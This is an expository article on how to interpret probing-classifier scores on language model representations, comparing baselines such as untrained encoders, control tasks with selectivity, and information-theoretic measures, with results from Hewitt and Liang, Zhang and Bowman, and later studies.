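# Which baseline separates what a representation encodes from what a probe learns

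## What a probe measures and why its score needs a baseline

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the internal vectors of a neural network. A language model turns every word it processes into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Probing is one way to find out what these vectors encode, which nobody can tell by looking at the numbers. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* traces the idea to two studies from 2015, in which Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. When such a classifier did well, researchers usually concluded that the vectors encode the property. Since about 2018, researchers have disputed whether that conclusion follows, largely because they disagree about what to compare the classifier's score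 with.

The encoder is the network that produces the vectors, and a word's representation is the vector the encoder computes for it at a given layer. Three encoders appear throughout the early experiments. ELMo (Peters and colleagues, 2018) processes a sentence in both directions with a two-layer recurrent network, which handles words one after another. BERT (Devlin and colleagues) is a transformer, in which each word's vector can draw on all the other words in the sentence at once. RoBERTa (2019) has the same architecture as BERT but was trained longer and on more text. All three produce contextual representations, which means the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

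### A probing experiment on part-of-speech tagging

Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a typical set-up in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English in which linguists had marked each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags, such as NN for a singular noun and JJ for an adjective. They used the traditional split, which has 39,832 training sentences and separate sentences for development and testing. They ran ELMo over the sentences and kept the vector h that it computed for each word. Each vector, paired with its word's tag, is one training example.

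The probe receives only that vector, not the word's spelling or its neighbours. From the vector it computes a probability for each of the 45 tags, and training adjusts the probe's weights until the correct tags get high probabilities. The encoder's weights stay frozen, because otherwise training would add part-of-speech information to the vectors and the experiment would no longer measure the original encoder. Finally, the experimenters test the probe on vectors from sentences they held back from training. The held-out accuracy is the percentage of these vectors for which the tag with the highest probability is correct.

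Researchers first choose a probe family, the set of functions from which training picks one. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b). Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) adds an intermediate step, softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative numbers to zero. This step lets the probe combine features in ways that no weighted sum can, but it also makes the probe much larger. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 adjustable numbers, while a multilayer probe with the 1,000 intermediate units that Hewitt and Liang used by default has over a million. On the first layer of ELMo, their linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and their multilayer probe 97.3%.

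A word type is a word as a dictionary item, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) uses the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love" to show that part-of-speech tagging can require context. The type "blind" has two tokens here, an adjective in the first sentence and a verb in the second. Someone who knew only the type would have to guess the tag, and the same guess for both tokens would be wrong for one of them.

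### Two explanations for a high score

We can't tell from the score alone whether 97.2% is high. Belinkov raises the same question about an invented score of 87.8. Unlike "blind", most English words nearly always carry the same tag, so giving each word type its most frequent tag already does well.

Suppose a vector makes it easy to recover which word it stands for but encodes nothing about grammar. A probe could still score well by memorizing from the labelled examples that "pizza" is a noun, "the" is a determiner, and so on for each word. Its information about parts of speech would then come from the labels rather than the encoder. Held-out testing can expose a probe that has memorized particular sentences, but it does not catch this, because most tokens in new sentences belong to word types the probe saw in training, and the memorized list still works for those.

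Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, still use this case to explain that a good grammatical-category score can mislead because the probe may be relying on word identity and getting the category only as a by-product. The worry is realistic for current models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, word identity "can be easily read out linearly" from the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Even a linear probe therefore has the information it needs to memorize which category each word belongs to.

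Hewitt and Liang ask: does the representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" They also observe that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. Different inputs then always give different vectors, so the vector determines the input, at least in principle, and any rule that assigns tags to words in sentences corresponds to a rule that assigns tags to vectors. A large enough probe family contains that rule, or something close to it, and a probe will learn it with enough data. For example, a plain text file loses nothing of the text, and one can train an excellent part-of-speech tagger on text files, but few people would say that the file encodes parts of speech.

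This argument shows that accuracy alone cannot rule out that the 97.2% came from the probe, and that the doubt grows with the size of the probe and its training set. It does not prove that the score came from the probe, because real probes and treebanks are finite. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) ties the difficulty to the purpose of a probe. The source of a classifier's performance doesn't matter when people only want it to perform well, but they build a probe to find out how easily a property can be extracted from the vectors. A probe that learns the task by itself confounds that measurement.

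Low scores are also ambiguous. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that a probe may fail because the information is absent or because the probe is not expressive enough to extract it. In Belinkov's formal description of the method, the score depends on the encoder, the encoder's training data, the probe and the probe's training data, but only the first two belong to the object under study.

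### Measuring information in bits

Several proposals replace accuracy with quantities from information theory. As a simple example, suppose there are only two tags, noun and verb, and each applies to half of all tokens. The entropy of the tag, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over the tags t, is the average uncertainty about the tag before one has seen anything. With two equally likely tags, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

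Now let the encoder produce just two different vectors, equally often. Tokens with the first vector are nouns 90% of the time, and tokens with the second are verbs 90% of the time. Seeing the vector removes much of the uncertainty but not all of it. What remains is the conditional entropy H(T | R), where R stands for the representation, and here it is 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the reduction:

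I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Calculating this requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real experiment. The experimenter has a probe's estimates instead. Suppose the probe identifies the likelier tag but gives it a probability of 75% instead of 90%. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct tag, which is 0.9 × 0.415 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.574 bits. A perfect probe would reach 0.469 bits, which is 0.105 bits lower. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It measures how far apart the two are, is never negative, and is zero only if they agree.

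An experimenter who substitutes the probe's cross-entropy for the unknown conditional entropy will estimate the mutual information at 1 − 0.574 = 0.426 bits, which is too low by exactly the KL divergence. Pimentel and colleagues show that, in general, entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and that the bound gets tighter as the probe improves. In practice, experimenters can only approximate this bound, because they have to average the cross-entropy over a finite set of labelled words. Bits and accuracy also measure different things, since the cautious probe and the perfect one in the toy case have different cross-entropies but choose the same tag every time, and so both have an accuracy of 90%.

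Belinkov remarks that one can regard the training of any probe as an estimate of mutual information. But mutual information takes no account of how hard it is to get the information out. Scramble the vectors with some fixed, reversible procedure of enormous complexity, and the mutual information with the tags stays at 0.531 bits, though a linear probe that worked before might now do no better than chance. (With only two vectors it would cope, of course. With the millions that a real encoder produces, it would not.)

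### What "encodes" can mean

Researchers disagree about the scrambled vectors because "encodes" has no agreed meaning. Belinkov found that earlier papers described successful probing as evidence of the quality, readability, extractability or usability of information, often without defining these terms.

Pimentel and colleagues treat mutual information with the property as the natural measure of what a representation encodes. On that view, the scrambled vectors encode part of speech exactly as well as the originals, and it makes no sense to ask whether a probe's score is due to the representation or the probe. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of where in language models various aspects of word meaning are accessible, instead relies on linear probes, on the grounds that more expressive ones can reconstruct information that the vectors do not explicitly encode. By that standard, the scrambled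 vectors would not count as encoding part of speech. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe a comparative sense that is also in use, in which a representation encodes a property if probing it gives higher accuracy than probing a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context. A researcher who uses this sense cannot say whether a representation encodes a property without specifying the baseline.

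Recent work has not settled whether a property that the probe computes counts as encoded. Barez and colleagues hold that when a complex probe works out a property from other features, the property is only "computable from" the representation and not "encoded in" it. Yet when they list the appropriate uses of probing, they treat the presence of information and "P is encoded" as the same finding. A property computable from a vector is present in it in the mutual-information sense, so the two passages are hard to reconcile.

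A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the representation, but the model uses it only if the model's output depends on that information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of a property that is decodable but unused. Let a label be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let a model give class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of the label minus 2. The model always predicts class 0, because class 1 scores −2 or −1, but the class 1 score reveals the label perfectly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that real networks can also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. A better baseline for the probe's score cannot establish that a model uses a property, so researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the information from the vectors and watching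 the output.

### What a comparison can change

Simple reference points for a probe's score include the accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, human accuracy, and the accuracy of the best published tagger. These show how high the score is, but not how much of it comes from the representation and how much from the probe's own learning. To find that out, the experimenter has to repeat the measurement with something changed.

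A baseline can alter the representation while keeping the labels and the probe family fixed. The probe is then trained on poorer vectors: word vectors that ignore context, vectors from an untrained encoder with random weights, or the original vectors after a function has removed some of their information. Any accuracy the probe still reaches does not depend on what was removed.

A baseline can also keep the representation and change the labels, which tests how well the probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's vectors and gave each word type a random tag, the same for all its tokens, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one. *Where meaning lives* uses a similar method but shuffles the true values of each feature.

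Researchers can also keep the vectors and labels unchanged and examine the probe, either by comparing small probe families with large ones or by measuring how much data or how many bits a probe needs to succeed. Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual preference for small probes and would always choose the most accurate one, because it gives the tightest bound. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues change the probe's input. They supply the baseline together with the representation, so that only what the representation adds can raise the score.

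These comparisons subtract different things, so they may disagree. Researchers now tend to use several together. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, requires both a task with randomized labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface features. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, random representations and a measure of probe complexity, but give no rule for cases where one favours a representation and another does not.

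## Comparison with an untrained encoder

One baseline uses vectors from an untrained encoder with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does better on the trained encoder's vectors, the improvement can be attributed to training, since the two networks are otherwise alike. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports a surprisingly small gap between the two. Several later proposals respond to that result.

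### Four training tasks and a network with no training

Zhang and Bowman mainly wanted to know which training task teaches an encoder the most syntax. They trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the type of recurrent network also used in ELMo, to predict the next word of a text (language modelling), translate English sentences into German (translation), generate a sentence's neighbour (skip-thought), or reproduce the input sentence (autoencoding). Earlier comparisons had often confused the effect of the task with that of the training text, so Zhang and Bowman drew all their text from the same news-related collections, using between 1 million and 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation).

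Most of their encoders had two layers and read each sentence in both directions. For language modelling, they trained one network left to right and another right to left, then joined the two vectors for each word. They left one LSTM untrained. Its weights, including the input word vectors, were drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, and its biases were zero.

They then froze all the networks and trained multilayer probes on three tasks. Each probe had 1,000 hidden units and received a single vector as input. The first task was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank. The second was supertagging in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), where a word's tag describes how it combines with its neighbours. A transitive verb, for example, has the supertag (S\NP)/NP because it takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. The data contain 1,327 supertags, and choosing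 the right one depends on context much more than choosing a part of speech does. The third task was to identify a nearby word, such as the word two places back.

Zhang and Bowman also built a simple baseline that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the labelled data. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of this baseline, the first layer of the untrained LSTM, and the better layer of the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the language model's lead over the untrained LSTM.

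| Task | Share of labelled data | Tag list | Untrained LSTM | Language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

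With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM beats the list by 3.8 points on parts of speech and by 13.8 on supertags. The list ignores context, so most of this extra accuracy must come from context that the LSTM's random weights passed to the probe. The untrained LSTM's lead over the list is more than half as large as the language model's.

With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the language model loses 2.1 points on parts of speech, while the untrained LSTM loses 19.2 and falls below the list.

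The amount of labelled data can even reverse a conclusion. On the full data, the first layers of the autoencoders trained on 63 million sentences scored about 92% on parts of speech, less than the untrained LSTM. On 1% of the data, the same layers scored between 80% and 81%, well above the untrained LSTM's 74.5%. The same encoders therefore suggest that learning to copy sentences makes parts of speech harder to read from the vectors in the first case and easier in the second. A gap over an untrained encoder means little unless the researcher also reports how many labelled examples the probe had.

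The trained and untrained encoders must also have the same architecture. A left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than the untrained LSTM's 85.4%. This doesn't show that training was useless, because the untrained LSTM read in both directions. Its vectors could reflect later words, which the left-to-right model had not yet seen.

### Why a random network scores well

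Zhang and Bowman connect their result to reservoir computing, an older technique in which researchers fix a random network (the reservoir) and train only a readout, a classifier that takes the network's states as input. A probe on an untrained encoder is such a readout. Zhang and Bowman mention speech recognition and time series prediction among the technique's uses.

A simple recurrent network, without the extra machinery of an LSTM, shows why this can work. At each word it computes a new state

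h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1}),

where x_t is the vector of the current word, h_{t−1} is the previous state, W and U are matrices of weights, and g is a nonlinear function. If we ignore g and substitute the formula into itself, we get

h_t = Wx_t + UWx_{t−1} + U²Wx_{t−2} + …

The state is a sum of traces, one for each word so far. A word's trace depends on which word it was and how many steps ago it came, because each later step multiplies the trace by U. When W and U are random and the vectors have hundreds of entries, the traces are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little with one another and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Older traces fade if U shrinks them. In an LSTM, a gate also controls how much of the old memory survives each step. With small random weights and zero biases, this gate stays near one half, so earlier words fade gradually.

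The word "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". Its input vector is the same in both sentences, but after the random LSTM processes them, the vector for "blind" contains some information about "is" in the first and about "can" in the second. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn that "blind" is an adjective after "is" and a verb after "can". The probe learns this grammar from the labels, and the encoder only adds information about the neighbouring words to the vector.

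Such a probe has to learn from its labels what each random trace means, and 400 sentences contain few examples of most words. In a trained encoder, words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors, so what the probe learns about one word carries over to others. The scores for the input word vectors, which contain no context, fit this explanation. With all the labels, the language model's word vectors scored 90.6% on parts of speech and random ones scored about 90.2%. With 1% of the labels, they scored 89.7% and about 79%. Random mixing in the untrained LSTM's first layer lowered the latter score to 74.5%, probably because the probe had too few examples to distinguish the traces of neighbouring words from noise.

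Zhang and Bowman used their third task to test whether the probe was memorizing words and their neighbours. If the trained encoders led because word identities were easier to read from their vectors, probes should also name nearby words better from those vectors. All the trained LSTMs did worse on this task than the untrained one. In the short published version, Zhang and Bowman write that untrained LSTMs preserve their inputs better, and they conclude that the trained encoders capture real syntactic features. The result supports that conclusion for the difference between the two scores, because readable word identities would have put the untrained network ahead. It does not show how much of the language model's 96.9% the probe got by memorizing, since trained vectors also contain word identities.

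### What the comparison counts as encoding

This baseline suits the sense of "encodes" in which a representation encodes a property if training has made the property easier to read from it. Training can rearrange the information about a sentence's tags so that a given probe can learn to extract it with the available labels, but training cannot add information that the sentence lacks.

According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper, such an experiment tests the hypothesis that the representation has features that predict the property. The hypothesis also requires that a specific probe family can use these features after specific training on a specific dataset, and that the features work better on new examples than those of a baseline representation.

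"Untrained" can also mean different things. Zhang and Bowman randomized all the weights, so the gap between their trained and untrained encoders includes everything that training contributed, even to the input word vectors. Hewitt and Liang ran a random bidirectional LSTM over ELMo's trained word vectors, so their gap includes only what ELMo learned about combining words, not what it learned about words in isolation.

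Whether the baseline keeps the trained word vectors matters most when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, the language model's word vectors alone reached 89.7% on parts of speech, only 5.1 points below its best layer. Much of the 20-point gap in the table may therefore come from better word vectors rather than from what the network learned about context. A researcher studying context should keep the trained word vectors in the baseline, while one measuring the overall effect of training should randomize all the weights, including the word vectors.

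### Two objections to the baseline

Subtracting the random LSTM's score from the trained encoder's score removes the architecture's contribution. The random LSTM's vectors carry context that a probe can use to choose supertags, and a user of the trained encoder benefits from its architecture too. The difference between the scores is therefore useful for measuring what training added, but it underestimates what the trained encoder's vectors make available.

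The subtraction is useful when the architecture produces a pattern that researchers might otherwise attribute to learning. Belinkov and colleagues found that the first layer of translation models was better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman saw the same order in their untrained LSTM, which scored 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second. They inferred that the first layer's advantage comes from the properties of deep LSTMs and does not require a training task that favours it.

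Hewitt and Liang accept that a random baseline is useful because it shows what accuracy was possible before training, but they object that it does not directly measure what decisions a probe family can make on its own. Suppose probes reach 97% on a trained encoder and 96% on an untrained one. The one-point difference could mean that training added little, or that the probe is flexible enough to make up for poor vectors by memorizing.

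Subtracting the untrained encoder's score can also remove too much. Word identities are easier to read from untrained vectors, so a probe can memorize more from them than from trained vectors. The score on the untrained encoder then overstates how much memorization contributed to the score on the trained one. Hewitt and Liang argue that this happened with ELMo's second layer, where probes are about as accurate as on their untrained network but more selective. Using smaller training sets, as Zhang and Bowman do, reduces the problem because memorizing takes many examples, but Zhang and Bowman give no rule for how small the sets should be.

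### Test sets that reward memorization

Flaws in the test data could also explain the near-ties between trained and random encoders. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, a family of tests in which a probe labels one or two stretches of text from their vectors. The tests cover ten tasks, including parts of speech, names and the relations between words. Earlier work had found small differences between trained and random encoders on several of these tasks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reported that ELMo's accuracy was often no better than a random encoder's, and used this to argue for measuring codelength instead of accuracy.

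Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, which a probe can get right by memorizing. These made up 97.1% of test items for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank but only 3.4% for a dataset on relations between nouns. They then trained linear and multilayer probes on BERT, RoBERTa and fully random versions of both, and tested the probes again without the items they could have memorized.

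After the filtering, accuracy fell more for the random encoders than for the pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. For part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a multilayer probe then scored 84.3% on BERT's vectors and 48.8% on random BERT's, while a linear probe scored 83.3% and 24.8%. Memorizing hardly helps on the noun-relations dataset, and filtering lowered the scores there by less than 2%. A multilayer probe reached 65.0% on BERT and only 26.0% on its random version, which supports the same explanation.

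Still, the experiment does not fully explain the near-ties in earlier work, because the probe scores for Ray Choudhury and Kalra's own encoders were not close even before filtering. The drops they report imply that the multilayer probe had scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on random BERT. Removing the memorizable items widened the gap from 14 points to 35. The filter also did not separate the encoders in every test. A linear probe predicting whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on random BERT even after filtering.

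The 97.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the result from Zhang and Bowman's tag list. If nearly all test words had a single tag in the training data, a list should get nearly all of them right, but theirs got 89.9%. Their list had a limited vocabulary, which may account for part of the difference. Or the 97.1% may include every test word that occurs in the training data, whatever its tags. In that case the filtered set, which has only about 1,600 of the original 56,684 words by the reported share, consists mainly of words the probe never saw. A random encoder would do badly on these because its vectors for new words resemble nothing in the probe's training data. Handling unseen words better is a real advantage of trained encoders, but it is a narrower finding than encoding parts of speech better in general.

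### Random encoders in current practice

Researchers now use untrained encoders beyond language. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) applied the method to networks trained on large collections of EEG data, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They used linear probes to compare five public models and one of their own with "random-init twins" that had the same architecture but random weights. Because scores vary by layer, they chose the layer using validation data rather than test scores.

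In four groups of tasks added to the standard benchmarks, an untrained copy of the model matched or beat the trained one in nine of 23 comparisons: three of six on sleep stages, three of six on emotions, two of five on imagined movements and one of six on detecting the brain's response to a stimulus. All nine involve the same three models (EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba). The other public models, CBraMod and LaBraM, beat their untrained copies every time. CBraMod had the largest lead, with a balanced accuracy of 0.596 against 0.461 on sleep stages. So the result is evidence about particular models more than about EEG training in general. The input format may also have contributed, because it only partly matched what the models had seen in training, and a mismatch could handicap a trained network more than an untrained one.

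A random encoder is also one draw from many possible ones. Jeon and colleagues compared two independent draws in each of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The probe's scores, on scales from 0 to 1, differed by 0.030 on average. The largest difference was 0.115, for LaBraM on a test that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, where one random network scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. An experimenter who drew only the second network would have attributed far more of the trained encoder's score to training. Nine of the 23 differences above between trained and random encoders are smaller than 0.030. These nine are averages over three runs on other datasets, so they are somewhat more reliable than single draws, but few of them should count as evidence for either side.

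Zhang and Bowman also tried two random draws, whose first-layer scores agreed to within 0.1 points except on supertagging with 1% of the data, where they were 60.9% and 62.0%. Dataset size probably explains much of the contrast. The Penn Treebank has about 950,000 labelled words for training, while the Alzheimer's dataset has 347 stretches of EEG for training and 159, from only four people, for testing. Researchers with small datasets need several random encoders and should report the spread.

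Jeon and colleagues did not find that the trained models' advantage grows with less labelled data, the pattern that made the comparison so informative for Zhang and Bowman. When they cut the labelled data to 10%, the advantage grew by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 cases, and in three of those the matching random encoder was still ahead. One possible reason is that their full datasets were already small. Another is that EEG has no equivalent of word types, which recur with the same label, so a probe on a random encoder gains less from more examples.

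Jeon and colleagues also fitted the probe to a much simpler input, the strength of the signal in five frequency bands. This input gave better results than every trained model on emotions and imagined movements, including the models that had outperformed their randomly initialized counterparts. Outperforming an untrained encoder shows that training helped that architecture, but the property may still be easier to read from the raw signal without an encoder.

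## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorize, which the comparison with an untrained encoder does not measure directly. The task trains the probe to predict random labels from the trained encoder's vectors. If the probe also does well on these labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about the encoder.

### How to build a control task

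The labels have to be random but still learnable, so all tokens of a word type share one label. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign one of the 45 tags to each word type, so "pizza" might be labeled a determiner in every sentence. They sample the tags according to their real frequencies, so both tasks have a similar mix of labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains that no encoder can have learned these tags during its own training, because they are random. The encoder can supply only the word's identity. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and then output the tag it memorized for that word. It must memorize each word's tag separately, since the tag for "pizza" doesn't help predict the tag for "pasta".

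Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, for dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word points to its parent, the word it depends on. For example, "love" depends on "blind" in "greed can blind love". The probe predicts the position of each word's parent. In the control task, each word type is randomly assigned one of three behaviours with equal probability: its tokens attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These behaviours work in sentences of any length, whereas a fixed position would not. If "can" is assigned the first word, its parent in this sentence is "greed", and in another sentence it is whatever word comes first there. The links need not form a tree, but the comparison still holds because the real task also scores each word separately.

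### The best score a memorizer can reach

Memorization fails on words that the probe never saw in training. Pimentel and colleagues describe the best possible strategy for the part-of-speech control task. If the word type occurred in the training data, return its label from there, and otherwise return the most frequent tag. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of unseen tokens) × (1 − share of the most frequent tag).

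Suppose 3% of test tokens belong to types missing from the training data, and the most frequent tag covers 13% of tokens. The strategy gets all the seen tokens right and 13% of the unseen ones, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4%. A control score close to this ceiling means the probe can recover word identity from the vectors almost perfectly and can store an arbitrary label for nearly every word that affects the score. The best real-task scores on ELMo are also close to this ceiling, so a probe that memorizes well has a selectivity near zero.

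### Results on the first layer of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes and multilayer probes with one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a weight matrix between them. The table gives per cent accuracy on the real and control tasks, and their difference, selectivity. The default probes have up to 1,000 hidden units and no other restrictions. Dropout sets each of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero with probability 0.4 during training. For the tuned probes, Hewitt and Liang picked settings by hand that gave high accuracy and high selectivity.

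| Probe | Speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
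| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the default linear probe and the default probe with one hidden layer differ by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probe's slight lead on the real task may come from its greater capacity and not from finding more information in ELMo. Even the linear probe assigned the right random tag to 71.2% of tokens, probably partly because a small number of frequent words make up much of any English text.

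For dependency edges, the default probe with one hidden layer learned the random rule slightly better than the real one, giving a selectivity of −0.7. ELMo's vectors may still contain syntax. The real task requires the probe to work out how words relate in a particular sentence, while the control task only requires it to learn one of three behaviours for each word and locate the first and last words. Guessing among three behaviours also succeeds more often on unseen words than guessing among the 45 tags in the part-of-speech task. The −0.7 on edges is therefore on a different scale from the 4.5 on parts of speech, and selectivity is mainly useful for comparisons within one task.

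In their discussion, Hewitt and Liang give the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 without regularization, but their table lists 16.7 for the probe with dropout and 6.6 for the default. The table is almost certainly right, because a second default run in the same paper gave 6.7. With the corrected figure, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 5 to 7 points higher than that of the two default multilayer probes, rather than 15 to 17.

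### Which restrictions made probes more selective

Regularization is normally used to close the gap between a probe's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Closing that gap does not stop a probe from memorizing word types, because a memorized list also works on new sentences. Dropout, the most common method in earlier probing work, lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes on parts of speech. It raised the selectivity of the linear and bilinear probes, but on dependency edges it raised that of the probe with one hidden layer only from −0.7 to 0.7.

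Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, a multilayer probe lost 0.1 points on real parts of speech and 12.2 points on the control task. All the information from the vector then has to pass through ten numbers. These are enough to tell 45 tags apart if words with the same tag lie close together, but too few to store much of an arbitrary list of words. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than they need to be. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, especially for dependency edges, but only at certain strengths. Stopping training early did little for parts of speech but made the multilayer probes for edges more selective.

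Cutting the number of training sentences raised selectivity on parts of speech, which fits the idea that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list. But part of the increase arises because more test tokens then belong to types not seen in training, so even a perfect memorizer would score lower on the control task. On dependency edges, smaller training sets also made the probes much less accurate on the real task.

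These results show a trade-off between selectivity and accuracy, but they don't establish how much of one is worth giving up for the other. With dropout, the bilinear probe for edges has a selectivity of 16.7 and an accuracy of 90.4%, while the probe with two hidden layers has a selectivity of 1.3 and an accuracy of 94.7%. The extra 4.3 points could reflect memorization or syntax that a bilinear function cannot extract. Hewitt and Liang lean towards the second explanation, because multilayer probes remained the most accurate on this task even after being tuned for selectivity. They accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer a multilayer probe for this reason.

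### Encoding as readability without memorization

In the sense that the control task assumes, a representation encodes a property if a probe can read the property from it without being able to easily memorize labels for word types. A toy example in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* shows why someone might want this restriction. A language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and an encoder outputs only two symbols, M and N, which roughly separate some parts of speech but do not distinguish R from S. A probe on these symbols will confuse R with S, correctly showing that the encoder did not learn the distinction. But if the encoder's output also identifies the word it came from, a flexible probe can memorize which words are R and which are S, and its high score will hide the encoder's failure to distinguish them.

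A low control score makes this explanation less likely, but it does not measure how much of the real score came from memorization. The linear probe's 71.2% on the control task doesn't mean that 71.2 of its 97.2 points on the real task came from memorized words. It may have memorized much less, because the real task has patterns that are easier to learn. It may also have relied on word identity more than the control score suggests, because real tags follow regularities across word types, such as shared endings, so a probe needs less capacity to learn the usual tags of real words than random ones. Selectivity is best understood as a measure of how freely a probe can assign labels to words, given a particular set of vectors.

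### The case against punishing memorization

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines but object to control tasks, arguing that they remove ambiguity from the language. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. This makes the task trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it as well as any probe. They prefer to change the representation with what they call a control function, for example by reducing each vector to its word type.

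Hewitt and Liang would probably accept the point about the list, since they give much the same ceiling and want a task that only memorization can solve. A probe also has a harder job than the list, because it receives a vector and must first recover the word. But the objection exposes a problem with subtracting the control task score from the real task score. The control task is easier than the real one because context doesn't matter, and harder because similar words no longer have similar labels. The difference between the scores reflects both changes as well as the probe's capacity.

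Pimentel and colleagues also question why memorization should count against a probe. People learn words partly by heart, and knowing that "pizza" is a noun is part of knowing English. Choosing probes for high selectivity, they argue, favours those that are bad at something language requires. This objection is not decisive, because Hewitt and Liang do not deny that memorized facts are linguistic knowledge. They are concerned with whether the representation or the probe did the memorizing. If ELMo learned during training that "pizza" behaves like other nouns, its vectors should reflect this, and a probe with little capacity can find it. If the probe learned the fact from the treebank's labels, its success is not evidence about ELMo. However, selectivity cannot show where a particular fact was learned, and a probe capable of memorizing gets low selectivity even if it never memorizes on the real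 task.

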